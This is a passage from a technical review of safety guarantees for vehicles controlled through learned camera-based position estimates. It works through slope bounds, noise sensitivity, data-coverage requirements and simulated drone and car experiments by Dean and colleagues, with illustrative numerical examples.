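where $\hat x_k$ is the estimated position. (The numbers here are illustrative.) If perception is exact, the position moves halfway to the reference at each step. The map is exact everywhere between −1 and 1 except at 0.45, where it returns 0. It also returns 0 at −1, at 1 and everywhere beyond.

| Step | Reference | Position with exact perception | Position with one bad point | Estimate with one bad point |
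|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.44 | 0 |

At step 1, the system lands on the bad point. The position estimate there is 0, so the controller leaves out the correction and the system reaches the edge of the interval at step 2. From then on, both the estimate and the reference are 0, so the controller does nothing and the position grows by a fifth at every step, rising above 6 by step 12.

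Randomly chosen test positions would almost certainly miss the bad point, and so would the samples used to estimate $S$, which would all give a slope of zero. Proposition 3.2 excludes such a point by assuming a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, which cannot exist if the error jumps by 0.45 over an arbitrarily short distance. The guarantee therefore depends on that assumption. Real cameras are unlikely to fail at one exact position, but a pole could hide a lane marking from a strip of positions a few centimetres wide, and a thousand test images might all miss the strip.

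Standard statistical tools do not easily fill this gap. Dean and colleagues note that the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, typically does not give a consistent estimate of a maximum. They also cite work in which billions of samples are needed to guarantee 99.999 per cent reliability using measures of tail risk.

### A bound for weighted averages

Dean and Recht's weighted average of training positions, a method known as Nadaraya–Watson regression, has an error bound that depends almost entirely on the training data. For a fixed image $z$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

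$$\lVert \hat h(z) - h(z) \rVert \le \gamma L_h + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s_T(z)}} \sqrt{\log \frac{p^2 \sqrt{s_T(z)}}{\delta}}$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the estimated position, $h(z)$ is the true one and $p$ is the number of position coordinates.

The term $\gamma L_h$ bounds the error from averaging over different places, an error that perfect labels would not reduce. Only training images within the bandwidth $\gamma$ of the current image contribute to the average. Since positions differ by at most $L_h$ per unit of difference between their images, each contributing position lies within $\gamma L_h$ of the true one, so their average does too.

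The other term comes from label noise. In Dean and Recht's setting, a simple but noisy sensor supplies the training positions, and $\sigma$ is the largest error it can make in any coordinate. The term shrinks as the weighted count $s_T(z)$ rises. The proof requires this count to be at least 1. The logarithm grows slowly as the allowed failure probability $\delta$ gets smaller.

A smaller bandwidth reduces the first term but leaves fewer images to average. For example, if a drone's training positions fill a plane evenly, halving the bandwidth divides the number of images averaged by four.

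| $\gamma L_h$ (m) | Weighted count | Noise term (m) | Total bound (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.125 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The middle row is the best of the three. More training data would raise all the counts and lower the best bandwidth, so both terms would shrink.

The constant $L_h$ creates the same problem as $S$, since a finite set of images shows only how fast position changed between those images. The engineer needs $L_h$ to know how far to trust the map, but can run the map without it.

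This bound also covers only an image chosen in advance, while a vehicle in closed loop encounters a long series of images that depend on its own errors. The paper proves another bound that covers every image from a whole region, under a sampling plan in which the vehicle starts from a reset, drives to a randomly chosen position and records one image, then repeats this $T$ times. The positions come from a region about 1.4 times as wide as the one of interest, so that places near the edge of the region of interest have sampled positions on all sides. With the best bandwidth, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

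### The cost in data

Both approaches become harder as the number of variables grows. To estimate $S$, the extra samples must cover the ball around each training point. Covering a ball of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes about 100 samples in two dimensions and a million in six, by the grid count of Dean and colleagues. With 200 training points, the totals are 20,000 samples in two dimensions and 200 million in six. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) finds that estimating a Lipschitz constant from random samples gets harder in high dimensions regardless of the function, so a better formula is unlikely to remove the problem.

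For the weighted average, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error bound takes $2^{p+4}$ times as much data, where $p$ is the number of coordinates. That is 64 times as much for two coordinates and 1,024 times for six. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a million times as much data for two coordinates and ten billion times for six.

Part of this data requirement comes from the proof. Dean and Recht first show that the weighted count grows in proportion to $T$, but then use only its square root in the later bound. If the rest of the proof holds with the full count, balancing the same two terms gives a rate of $T^{-1/(p+2)}$. Halving the error would then take 16 times as much data for two coordinates and 256 times as much for six, which is less than before but still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

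The paper's guarantee also holds only above a minimum sample size, and the formula for that minimum has large constants. The minimum is roughly 100 million images for two coordinates, label errors of at most 0.1 in the paper's units, a failure probability of 5 per cent, and a controller that does not amplify perception errors, even with the most favourable smoothness constants possible. Dean and Recht trained on about 2,000 images in their simulations. The theorem is thus more useful for showing how the data requirement grows with dimension than for deciding how many images to collect.

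The dimension in the exponent of these formulas is the number of variables that determine the image, not the number of pixels. A drone at fixed height and orientation has a two-dimensional problem even if each image contains 360,000 numbers, which is why the method is feasible. If the height and the three orientation angles also vary, the problem has six dimensions.

Leeman and colleagues trained on 300,000 images for a simulated car with four state variables and on 2 million for a quadrotor with ten. They started from a vision network that others had pretrained on general images, and they did not try to ensure that every state was within a stated distance of a training example. A grid of 2 million points over ten variables would have only about four values per axis. Their systems worked with these datasets, but a worst-case guarantee would still require a number of images that grows exponentially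 with the number of state variables.

### Where smoothness fails

*ATOM-CBF* (2025), a later paper on safe control, still treats the perception error as a function of the state, but an unknown one, and attributes the error to limits of the model or gaps in its training data. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) assumes that the features a network extracts from an image are Lipschitz in the robot's state, and derives from this that its score for the view's familiarity also changes gradually with the state. Such assumptions can fail in several ways in real scenes.

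Occlusion can weaken this limit. In Dean and Recht's simulated city, a tall building blocked the drone's downward view at some positions, and a wall and a statue blocked the car's. When a camera passes the edge of an obstacle, much of the image changes within a short distance, so the error can change abruptly. When the obstacle fills the frame, positions some distance apart may give almost the same image, which makes $L_h$ very large. Extra training images from behind the statue help only if they show something that distinguishes one position from another.

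When places look alike, a map that uses one image at a time makes errors that neither a different network nor more data can remove. If two paved areas three metres apart produce the same image, the map must return the same estimate for both, so its error is at least 1.5 metres at one of them. If both places are in the training set, this error shows up as a large $R_0$. If only one is, the training error can be zero while the estimate at the other place is wrong by three metres. Measuring the distance between states may still reveal the problem, because the unseen place lies outside the validity radius, but measuring the distance between images will not, because the current image exactly matches a training image.

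Chou and colleagues require each image to identify only the part of the state that the network estimates, such as position and heading. A separate estimator works out velocity from successive measurements, so a still image does not have to show how fast a car is moving. This does not help where identical paving makes different positions look the same.

Feature matching can fail even where the view is clear and distinctive. The visual odometry that Dean and colleagues tested finds the stored image most like the current one, matches landmarks between the two, and calculates the camera's position from the matches. Wrong matches can make the estimate jump. If the error changes by two metres between a training point and a place half a metre away, $S$ is at least 4, four times the value for a map that ignores the camera. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that visual odometry may not be smooth when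 matching fails. Their simulated car stayed safe with it, which they take as a sign that no such failures occurred under their robust controller. The result supports that conclusion for those runs but doesn't establish that the error was smooth at places the car never visited.

Light and weather break the assumption in a different way, because they can make the same state produce many images. Dean and colleagues argue that their results extend to random variation in the image, such as pixel noise, changes in the brightness curve and small scattered occlusions, as long as the map's response to it stays bounded. The results would not cover low sun that hides the lane markings if the estimate then drifts by metres. An engineer can treat the sun's position as another variable and collect images across its range, but each added variable multiplies the number of samples needed.

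## When does a limited vision error keep the vehicle close to its data?

The slope bound limits the perception error only while the vehicle is within the validity radius of a training point, and the errors themselves may push the vehicle outside that radius. The other half of the argument is a limit on how far they can push it. Dean and colleagues derive this limit for a vehicle with known linear dynamics and a linear controller. The resulting inequality includes a term for the coverage of the reference trajectory.

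### How far errors can push a vehicle

Suppose a drone moves back and forth along a straight line. At step $k$ it has position $p_k$ and velocity $v_k$, in metres and metres per step:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k + w_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the change in velocity that the controller commands and $w_k$ is the change that the wind causes. The camera gives a position estimate $\hat p_k$ but no velocity, so the controller works out the velocity from the last two position estimates and its own last command:

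$$\hat v_k = \hat p_k - \hat p_{k-1} + u_{k-1}, \qquad u_k = -0.25\,(\hat p_k - p^{\mathrm{ref}}_k) - \hat v_k$$

The model and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose one estimate is a metre too high and all the others are exact. Two steps later, the drone is 1.25 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. After another step it is 0.25 metres behind, and then it runs slightly ahead for a while, by amounts that add up to 0.5 metres.

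In a linear system, the effects of errors at different steps add. If each error can be up to one metre and has whichever sign does the most harm, the drone can end up 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2 metres from where it would be without the errors. This worst-case distance is the drone's noise sensitivity, $G = 2$.

A constant error does less harm because some of these effects cancel. If every position estimate is one metre too far forward, the drone stops one metre short of its target. No controller can avoid this if the drone stays wherever it stops and the camera is its only source of position, because the readings are identical to accurate readings from a drone one metre further forward. $G$ is therefore at least 1 for such a vehicle.

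For a general linear system, Dean and colleagues write the state as a sum of responses to past disturbances $w$ and past perception errors $e$:

$$x_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \big( \Phi_{xw}(t)\, H w_{k-t} + \Phi_{xe}(t)\, e_{k-t} \big)$$

The matrix $\Phi_{xe}(t)$ contains the effect of an error on the state $t$ steps later, and $H$ specifies which parts of the state the disturbances act on. If we measure size by the largest value along any axis, $G$ is the largest total effect on any one state variable:

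$$G = \lVert \Phi_{xe} \rVert = \max_i \sum_{t} \sum_j \big| \Phi_{xe}(t)_{ij} \big|$$

For the drone, only the row for position matters, because velocity does not affect the image.

The half of the paper's Lemma 4.1 called "Generalization implies closeness" follows almost immediately. With perfect perception, the second part of the sum would be zero and the vehicle would stay within the planned distance $D$ of its training points, where $D$ includes the effects of wind and any starting offset. Perception errors of size at most $E$ add at most $G E$ to this distance, so the vehicle stays within $D + G E$ of those points.

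### The two bounds

Let $d$ be the vehicle's largest distance from its training points during the flight and $E$ the largest perception error. As long as $d$ is at most the validity radius $r$, both halves of the argument apply:

$$d \le D + G E, \qquad E \le R_0 + S d$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $d \le D + G R_0 + S G\, d$. If $S G$ is less than 1, we can collect the terms in $d$ and divide:

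$$d \le \frac{D + G R_0}{1 - S G}$$

Substituting the other way round gives $E \le R_0 + S D + S G E$, and so

$$E \le \frac{S D + R_0}{1 - S G}$$

These bounds are valid only if the first of them is no larger than $r$. Writing that requirement out and solving for $G$ gives the condition in Theorem 4.2:

$$G \le \frac{1 - D/r}{S + R_0/r}$$

Suppose the drone's perception map has a slope bound $S = 0.2$, a training error $R_0 = 0.05$ metres and a validity radius $r = 1$ metre, and the planned distance $D$ is 0.3 metres. The condition allows $G$ up to $0.7/0.25 = 2.8$, so a controller with $G = 2$ meets it. The drone then stays within $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ metres of its training points, and the perception error never exceeds $0.11/0.6 \approx 0.18$ metres.

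If $D$ is 0.6 metres, the limit on $G$ falls to 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 and the same controller no longer qualifies. The distance formula would give 1.17 metres, which is outside the one-metre validity radius. The proof does not cover that flight because the assumptions do not limit the perception error beyond this radius, though the drone may still fly well.

For each extra metre between the vehicle and its data, the vision error can grow by up to $S$ metres, which can push the vehicle up to $S G$ metres further in one trip round the loop. Here $S G$ is 0.4, as in the earlier lane-keeping example. According to the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop is stable if the amplifications around it multiply to less than 1.

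The bounds grow quickly as $S G$ approaches 1. With $D = 0.3$ and $G = 2$, increasing the slope bound $S$ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the distance bound from 0.67 metres to exactly 1 metre, and any larger $S$ breaks the condition. Since $G$ is at least 1 for the drone, $S$ must be below 1. A map that ignores the camera has $S = 1$, so it cannot satisfy the condition with any controller.

Dean and colleagues' poster and Dean (2021), *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, both print the error bound as $(D + R_0)/(1 - S G)$, omitting the $S$ that should multiply $D$. The $S$ comes from the proof, which starts from $E \le R_0 + S d$ and substitutes the bound on $d$. In the example, the printed formula gives 0.58 metres instead of 0.18. The omission makes the bound overcautious whenever $S$ is below 1, as it is for the drone, and too small when $S$ is above 1, which is possible for a vehicle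 whose $G$ is below 1. The condition on $G$ is correct as printed.

### Why the argument is not circular

The derivation assumed that the vehicle stays within $r$ of its training points and concluded that it stays within a distance no larger than $r$. Dean's proof has the same form. On its own, the proof seems to leave open the case in which leaving the validity radius causes the same perception failure that took the vehicle out of it.

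The timing of the errors rules this out. The sum for $x_k$ starts at $t = 1$, so the error at one step affects only later states. Let $d^*$ be the distance bound, 0.67 metres in the example. At the start, no perception error has yet had any effect, so the drone is within $D$ of its data, which is less than $d^*$. Now suppose it has been within $d^*$ at every step so far. All of these positions are inside the validity radius, so every error so far has been at most $R_0 + S d^*$, or 0.18 metres. The next position depends only on those errors, and its distance from the data is therefore at most

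$$D + G (R_0 + S d^*) = d^*$$

The two sides are equal because $d^*$ solves this equation. So the drone is also within $d^*$ at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. It could leave the validity radius only by making a large error while still inside it.

If $D$ is 0.6 metres, the argument fails. With perfect perception, the drone would stay within 0.60 metres of its data. The perception errors possible at that distance raise this bound to 0.94 metres, and those possible at 0.94 metres raise it to 1.08 metres, which is outside the validity radius.

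The theorem therefore assumes that the drone starts near the training data. If it starts in an unfamiliar place, its first estimate may be wrong by any amount, and no later step of the argument can make up for that.

### Coverage of the reference

$D$ depends on both the training data and the flight plan. Proposition 4.3 separates the two for a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints. The distance from the vehicle to a training point is at most the distance from the vehicle to its current waypoint plus the distance from that waypoint to the training point. The second part is never more than the reference coverage distance $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, if we pair each waypoint with its nearest training point. The first part is the vehicle's lag. If consecutive waypoints are at most $\Delta$ apart and the controller turns each metre of step into at most $T$ metres of lag, then

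$$D \le r_{\mathrm{ref}} + T \Delta$$

Substituting this into the condition on $G$ and multiplying through by $r$ turns the whole guarantee into a budget of distances:

$$r_{\mathrm{ref}} + T \Delta + G\,(R_0 + S r) \le r$$

The term in brackets is the largest perception error possible within the validity radius $r$, and multiplying it by $G$ gives the largest displacement that such errors can cause. The sum of this displacement, the lag and the gap $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ between the reference and the data must not exceed $r$. Wind adds another term to the sum. Coverage of the reference is a safety condition because if $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is too large, the sum exceeds $r$ and the proof fails, however well the vehicle tracks its path.

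Suppose the drone flies along its line on a calm day, with training images every 28 centimetres. The worst-covered waypoints are halfway between two images, so $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 14 centimetres. The controller above trails a steadily moving waypoint by four steps' worth of motion, so $T = 4$. If the waypoints advance by 4 centimetres per step, the lag is 16 centimetres and $D$ is at most 30 centimetres, as in the first example. If the drone flies the same route with the same training data at 11.5 centimetres per step, the lag is 46 centimetres, the upper bound on $D$ rises to 60 centimetres and the guarantee no longer holds. The fastest speed at which the guarantee holds is 9 centimetres per step.

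The proposition is overly conservative for this flight. A drone that trails its waypoint along a straight line is still above ground that the images cover, so its distance from the nearest image never exceeds 14 centimetres if perception is perfect. The lag increases this distance at a bend, where the drone cuts the corner and leaves the line of images. An engineer who knows the route in advance can simulate the flight with perfect perception and calculate $D$ directly. The proposition is more useful when the waypoints arrive one at a time during the flight, which is the case Dean considers.

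It isn't enough for the reference to lie within the validity radius. In the yard with five training images one metre apart, the perception map had $S = 0.2$, $R_0 = 0.05$ metres and $r = 0.6$ metres. Assuming these values also hold when distance is measured along the worse of the two axes, as in the theorem, a flight ending at (4, 0.3) is farthest from the data halfway between two images, at 0.5 metres. This is within the validity radius, but the condition requires $G$ to be at most 0.59. Since $G$ cannot be below 1, no controller can meet it. Adding four images at the midpoints would reduce $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to 0.3 metres, and a controller with $G$ up to about 1.7 would then qualify if there were no drone lag or wind.

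Coverage would matter less if the slope bound held everywhere. As $r$ grows without limit, the condition on $G$ approaches $G \le 1/S$, which does not depend on $D$. Poor coverage would then increase the error and the distance but could not invalidate the guarantee. The first version of the paper, from June 2019, assumed a Lipschitz constant valid at all states, and its condition on the controller did not include distance from the data. The later version assumes the slope bound only near training points, which is more plausible but requires the engineer to show that the vehicle will stay near them.

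### Choosing a controller

An engineer can reduce $G$ by making the controller react less strongly to each image, but this also lets the wind carry the vehicle further, which increases $D$. Suppose the drone has to hover 14 centimetres from its nearest training image, in wind that at each step changes its velocity by up to 2 centimetres per step. The table compares three versions of the controller, which differ only in how strongly they respond to the estimated position and velocity. All three use the perception map from the first example.

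| Controller | Response to position | Response to velocity | $G$ | Deviation due to wind (m) | $D$ (m) | Largest $G$ allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 3.2 | No |
| Medium | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Slow | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.6 | No |

The fast controller holds the drone within 6 centimetres of its target if perception is perfect, but it multiplies perception errors by up to five. Much of this amplification comes from the velocity estimate, which is the difference between two position estimates and so can contain the errors of both. The slow controller has the lowest $G$ of the three but still fails, because wind alone pushes the drone most of the way to the validity radius, leaving little room for perception error.

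Dean describes the same conflict between the response to measurements and the response to waypoints. Part of this conflict is avoidable for waypoints, because a controller that receives the planned velocity along with each waypoint can remove most of the lag without reacting more strongly to the camera. It can't correct for wind this way, because in this model the camera is the only instrument that detects the wind's effect.

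Better data and better perception ease the conflict. If the image nearest the hover point were directly below it, $D$ would fall by 14 centimetres for all three controllers. The fast and slow controllers would still fail, the slow one with $D$ at 0.70 metres and a limit of 1.2. Halving $S$ to 0.1 as well would raise the limits to about 6.3 for the fast controller and 2 for the slow one, and all three would then pass.

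Trying controllers one at a time becomes impractical for a vehicle with many state variables. The usual automatic method combines a Kalman filter with fixed feedback gains. This combination is optimal on average for random noise of a known size, but perception errors depend on where the vehicle is, and the method puts no limit on $G$. Dean and colleagues therefore use System Level Synthesis, a framework that Yuh-Shyang Wang and colleagues introduced.

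The difficulty with searching for controller gains directly is that $G$ depends on them in a complicated way, since each command affects later measurements and therefore later commands. System Level Synthesis searches over the responses instead, such as the numbers $\Phi_{xe}(t)$ for each delay $t$. The physics of the vehicle imposes linear equations on these numbers, of which one set is

$$\Phi_{xe}(t+1) = A\, \Phi_{xe}(t) + B\, \Phi_{ue}(t)$$

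where $A$ and $B$ describe the vehicle's motion and $\Phi_{ue}(t)$ is the effect of an error on the command $t$ steps later. Any responses that satisfy all the equations correspond to some linear controller, and the method recovers it from them. $G$ and $T$ are both norms of responses, so the distance budget becomes a convex constraint, which standard software can handle. In their experiments, Dean and colleagues also required the effect of every error to vanish after 200 steps, to keep the number of unknowns finite.

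The full design problem minimises the worst-case combination of tracking error and control effort, for waypoint steps of up to $\Delta$ and perception errors of up to $\gamma$. One constraint is the budget, and another ensures that $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the perception error. The second constraint multiplies $\gamma$ by $G$, so the problem isn't jointly convex in the two. It is convex for a fixed $\gamma$, so the engineer solves it for a range of $\gamma$ values and keeps the best controller.

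The missing $S$ carries over into this second constraint. Dean's version requires

$$T \Delta + r_{\mathrm{ref}} + R_0 \le \gamma\,(1 - S G)$$

whereas the derivation above needs only $S\,(T \Delta + r_{\mathrm{ref}}) + R_0$ on the left. With $S$ below 1, the printed version still produces a valid controller, but it may plan for perception errors much larger than any that can occur. For the drone with $D = 0.3$ and $G = 2$, it would plan for 0.58 metres instead of 0.18. The resulting controller may react to the camera more cautiously than it has to, and track its path less closely.

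### Equal accuracy throughout a region

Dean and Recht avoid the feedback between distance and error, because their bound is a single number $\varepsilon$ that holds throughout the sampled region. Suppose the region extends a distance $b$ from its centre along each axis, and with perfect perception the vehicle would never be more than $m$ from the centre. Errors of up to $\varepsilon$ add at most $G \varepsilon$, so the vehicle stays inside the region if

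$$m + G \varepsilon \le b$$

The proof uses the same step-by-step reasoning as before. The error no longer grows as the vehicle moves away from a training point, so there is no factor of $1/(1 - S G)$. If the region extends one metre from its centre, $m$ is 0.3 metres and $G$ is 2, an error of up to 0.35 metres is acceptable.

This is the same distance budget as before, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $R_0 + S r$ and the edge of the sampled region in place of the validity radius. To bound the error, Dean and Recht need images throughout the region, including places outside the vehicle's planned path, while Dean and colleagues need training images only near the reference but must also know $S$.

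Dean and Recht also show that the engineer can design the controller as if perception were perfect, and they call such a controller certainty equivalent. Its worst-case cost exceeds the cost with perfect perception by at most $\varepsilon$ times a sensitivity similar to $G$, which also includes the extra control effort. The controller must still satisfy the inequality above. If it doesn't, they suggest adding the inequality to the design problem as a constraint on the responses.

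### Is the condition necessary?

Dean concedes that "robust control is notoriously conservative," and the theorem does assume that every perception error is as large as the slope bound permits and has the most harmful sign. Proposition 4.4 shows that no proof can allow larger values of $S G$ for every system unless it uses more information about the errors.

The proposition concerns a vehicle that should return to a fixed point, where there is a training image and perception is exact. $D$ and $R_0$ are then zero, so the theorem requires only that $S G$ be less than 1. The proposition also assumes that a constant error is the most harmful kind for the controller that is optimal when $G$ has no limit. Under that assumption, Dean and colleagues construct an error function with slope $S = 1/G$ for which this controller fails to bring the vehicle back. Limiting $G$ to a value below $1/S$ gives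 a controller that does bring it back.

For example, in the one-variable system $x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,\hat x_k$, an error of one metre moves the state by 0.5 metres at the next step, 0.25 at the one after and so on. These shifts add up to one metre, so $G$ is 1, and they are all in the same direction, so a constant error is the worst kind. If the perception map returns zero everywhere, its error is $-x$, whose slope has magnitude 1, so $S G$ is exactly 1. The estimate always places the vehicle at its target, so the controller does nothing and $x$ never changes.

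The same controller works with a different error of the same slope. If the map returns $2x$, the error is $+x$ and $S$ is again 1, but the controller takes the state to zero in one step. An engineer who knows only $S$ and $G$ can't distinguish the two maps, so a guarantee based on those numbers has to exclude both. An engineer who also knows that the map always overestimates the distance to the target could justify a weaker condition.

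Dean gives a second example, in which a vehicle is described by its position and velocity and a perception map reports both. The harmful error makes both readings too low, by amounts proportional to the position. The assumption about constant errors holds there for the standard controller, but it fails for the medium drone controller above, where a constant error of one metre causes a deviation of one metre and the worst sequence of errors causes a deviation of two.

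For that drone, the condition is stricter than necessary for at least some errors. Suppose its perception error is a fixed fraction of its distance from the target. The theorem guarantees a return to the target only if that fraction is below 0.5, but solving the equations of motion shows that the drone also returns if its estimates are less than 75 per cent too high or less than 100 per cent too low. At 75 per cent too high, it oscillates without settling. The smallest slope at which some error function can keep the drone from returning is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75, so the theorem's limit of 0.5 is at most a third too low.

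With $D$ and $R_0$ equal to zero, the proposition applies only to the $S G$ part of the condition. It doesn't show that a vehicle will fail if its reference lies too far from the data. Beyond the validity radius, the perception map may keep working for many metres or stop working immediately, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases.

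## What happened when coverage was tested on a simulated drone and car?

Two sets of simulations accompany the theory. In 2019, Dean and colleagues gave different controllers the same training data and path. In 2020, Dean and Recht used one controller and moved the path away from the data. In both, some vehicles stayed near their training data and others lost control, broadly as the theory predicts. But the vehicles were much simpler than real ones, and Dean and Recht showed only four closed-loop runs.

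### Four controllers with the same data

Dean and colleagues used two scenes. In one, the vehicle is a blurred white circle on a black background, in 64-by-64-pixel images. In the other, it is a car in CARLA with a dashboard camera that records 800-by-600-pixel images. Both follow the same equations of motion, in which each command changes the velocity along one of two axes and the velocity changes the position. To collect training images, a controller with access to the true state drove the vehicle around a repeating path with random shifts of up to 0.1 units. The training data therefore lay close to the path the vehicle would later have to follow by camera.

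A linear function estimated the position of the circle. For the car, Dean and colleagues tried two perception maps. Visual odometry used about 200 stored images from a single trip, while a small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, needed about 30,000. One likely reason for the difference is that visual odometry has camera geometry built in, whereas the network has to learn from examples how the view changes with position.

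Dean and colleagues plotted each map's perception error on test images against the nearest-point distance. If a map satisfies the slope bound, all the points on its plot lie below a straight line that starts at the training error $R_0$ and rises with slope $S$. They report this pattern for all three maps. The axes of the plots extend to distances of roughly 0.1 units for the linear function, 1 for visual odometry and 1.5 for the network, so the pattern is untested farther out. The paper doesn't give the values of $S$, $R_0$ and $r$ for these maps, so readers can't check how close each controller came to the theorem's limit.

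Dean and colleagues used two design methods, the usual combination of a Kalman filter with fixed feedback gains, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ control, which minimises the worst deviation that errors of a fixed maximum size can cause. With each method they built a standard controller and a robust one that also had to satisfy the theorem's limit on the noise sensitivity $G$. They compared the tracking errors over 200 runs. Both robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data, while the standard ones drove it away from the data, after which perception failed and the vehicle was lost.

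The failure of the standard $\mathcal{L}_1$ controller is more informative, because that method is already designed for the worst case. Its design wrongly assumes that the size of the perception errors doesn't depend on where the vehicle goes. In Dean's thesis, which reprints the plots, the tracking-error axis runs to about 10 units for visual odometry and 50 for the network. If the axes were scaled to fit the failed runs, the vehicle ended up far beyond the distances at which anyone had measured the perception error.

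The theorem's limit applies to every run, but the plots show only medians and quartiles, so a quarter of the runs could have strayed farther than the upper quartile without appearing in the figure. The comparison also doesn't show whether the full design method was necessary, since an engineer might have obtained a low enough $G$ by manually making a standard controller less aggressive.

Dean and colleagues also note that data collected with one controller do not represent the images a new controller will encounter, because the new controller takes the vehicle to different places. This was true of their own experiment, in which the training runs used the true state and the test runs used the camera. The robust controllers still worked because they kept the vehicle close enough to the training data that the difference did not matter.

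### The drone's training ring

Dean and Recht's drone flies 40 metres above a simulated city with its camera pointing straight down. To collect data, it flew in circles for 2,000 steps, at 100 steps per lap, guided by a position sensor with a typical error of 20 centimetres. The sensor's readings also served as the training labels. The radius of the circle at step $k$, in metres, was

$$20 \times \big[\,1.75 + 0.125\,(\lfloor k/100 \rfloor \bmod 4)\,\big]$$

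This gives four circles, with radii of 35, 37.5, 40 and 42.5 metres. The paper's text gives the outer radius as 45 metres, which the formula never reaches. The discrepancy does not affect the closed-loop tests, because the reference stays within 40 metres of the centre.

The drone flew each circle five times and aimed for the same 100 positions on every lap. The 2,000 images therefore cluster around roughly 400 places, a little over 2 metres apart along each circle. The repeated laps help average out the sensor noise but add little coverage.

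Dean and Recht compared four ways of estimating position from an image. Their theorem applies to the first, a weighted average of training positions. The second, kernel ridge regression, also measures how similar the current image is to each training image, but it fits each one's contribution so that the estimates match the recorded positions. The other two were visual odometry and SLAM.

They ran all four on a grid of 2,500 positions covering an area 100 metres wide. They compared errors at positions 37 to 42 metres from the centre with errors in the surrounding region, from 25 to 55 metres.

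| Method | Images it relies on | Errors within the ring | Errors outside the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 2,000 training images | Small | Larger |
| Kernel ridge regression | 2,000 training images | Small | Larger |
| Visual odometry | First 200 training images | Very small at many points, large at some | Larger |
| SLAM | Training images and every new image | Small | Small, except where a tall building blocks the view |

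Dean and Recht summarise the errors in a bar chart of the median and the 99th percentile, and give no values in the text. The chart has a logarithmic scale, marked at 1, 100 and 10,000 in the version in Dean's thesis. Only about 300 grid positions fall between 37 and 42 metres, so the 99th percentile leaves out the three worst. One such position can be enough to make a controller fail, as the example with a single bad point showed.

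The chart probably understates the benefit of coverage, because the boundaries of the two regions don't match the data. About a tenth of the surrounding region's area, the strip from 35 to 37 metres, is covered because it lies between two training circles. The comparison is also uneven for visual odometry. According to the formula, its 200 images all come from the circles at 35 and 37.5 metres, so most of the 37-to-42-metre band lies outside its reference data.

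Dean and Recht found that pretrained features from ResNet-18, a network trained to classify photographs, gave no benefit over raw pixels, though they give no figures for this comparison. One possible reason is that a classifier has to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, so its features may suppress the small shifts that reveal where the camera is.

### Two ellipses

In the closed-loop test, the drone had to follow an ellipse extending 40 metres north and south of its centre and $20a$ metres east and west. It used the weighted average for perception and the same controller that had flown the training circles. Dean and Recht tried $a = 1.9$ and $a = 1.6$. The coverage figures in this table are calculated from the formulas for the circles and ellipses, assuming the training positions are spread evenly along the four circles.

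| | $a = 1.9$ | $a = 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to the centre | 38 m | 32 m |
| Reference steps inside the innermost training circle | 0 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Reference coverage distance $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | At most 1.8 m | 3.0 to 3.2 m |
| Result | The drone follows the path | The drone loses control |

The failure must come from the images, because the controller cannot explain the difference between the two cases. The vehicle model and the controller are both linear, so changing $a$ affects neither $G$ nor the stability of the loop. Under the published equations, a drone with exact position estimates would trace the intended ellipse almost exactly in both cases, about 20 degrees behind its moving target.

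According to Dean and Recht, the errors grew as the path led the drone into the thinly sampled area, until the drone left the region the data covered and became unstable. The formula for the weighted average suggests how this started. Every estimate is an average of training positions, and none of those is much closer to the centre than 35 metres, so when the drone is 32 metres out, the estimate is still almost 35. The controller steers inward to bring the estimate down to 32, but the estimate hardly changes, so the controller keeps steering inward and takes the drone farther from its data. In this area the map behaves much like one that copies the nearest training position. Such a map has a slope bound of 1 and cannot meet the theorem's condition with this kind of vehicle.

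Once no training image is similar enough to contribute, the map returns the centre of the ring wherever the drone is. The plot of the failed run covers roughly 40 steps, less than half a lap. In Dean's thesis, the axis for the drone's path runs to 200 metres from the centre, about five times the radius of the ring. The drone briefly regained accurate estimates but did not recover, probably because it was already moving too fast in the wrong direction.

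An increase of less than 2 metres in $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ thus made the difference between success and failure. That figure isn't a general threshold, because Dean and Recht tested no ellipse between the two, and the distance at which control fails depends on the perception map, the controller and the ground below. Both ellipses were narrow in the same direction, so the drone crossed the gap in its data over the same two parts of the city. Rotating the ellipse would have shown whether the result depended on what the camera saw there.

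### The car's missing headings

The car experiment used the same method at a smaller scale, with training circles of radius 19.25 to about 23.4 metres, though the text again gives a different outer radius, 24.75 metres. The camera was at ground level and pointed in the direction of travel, so the image depended on heading as well as position. The car had to follow the ellipse with $a = 1.9$, which stays between 20.9 and 22 metres from the centre. With the weighted average, the car lost control even though every point on this path is within about a metre of a training position.

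Dean and Recht attribute the failure to sparse sampling of the heading. The car had always driven round the circles in the same direction, so at each place the camera had pointed along the circle, except for small variations and when the car changed circles. If we plot position and heading in three dimensions, the training data form a few thin loops with empty space around them.

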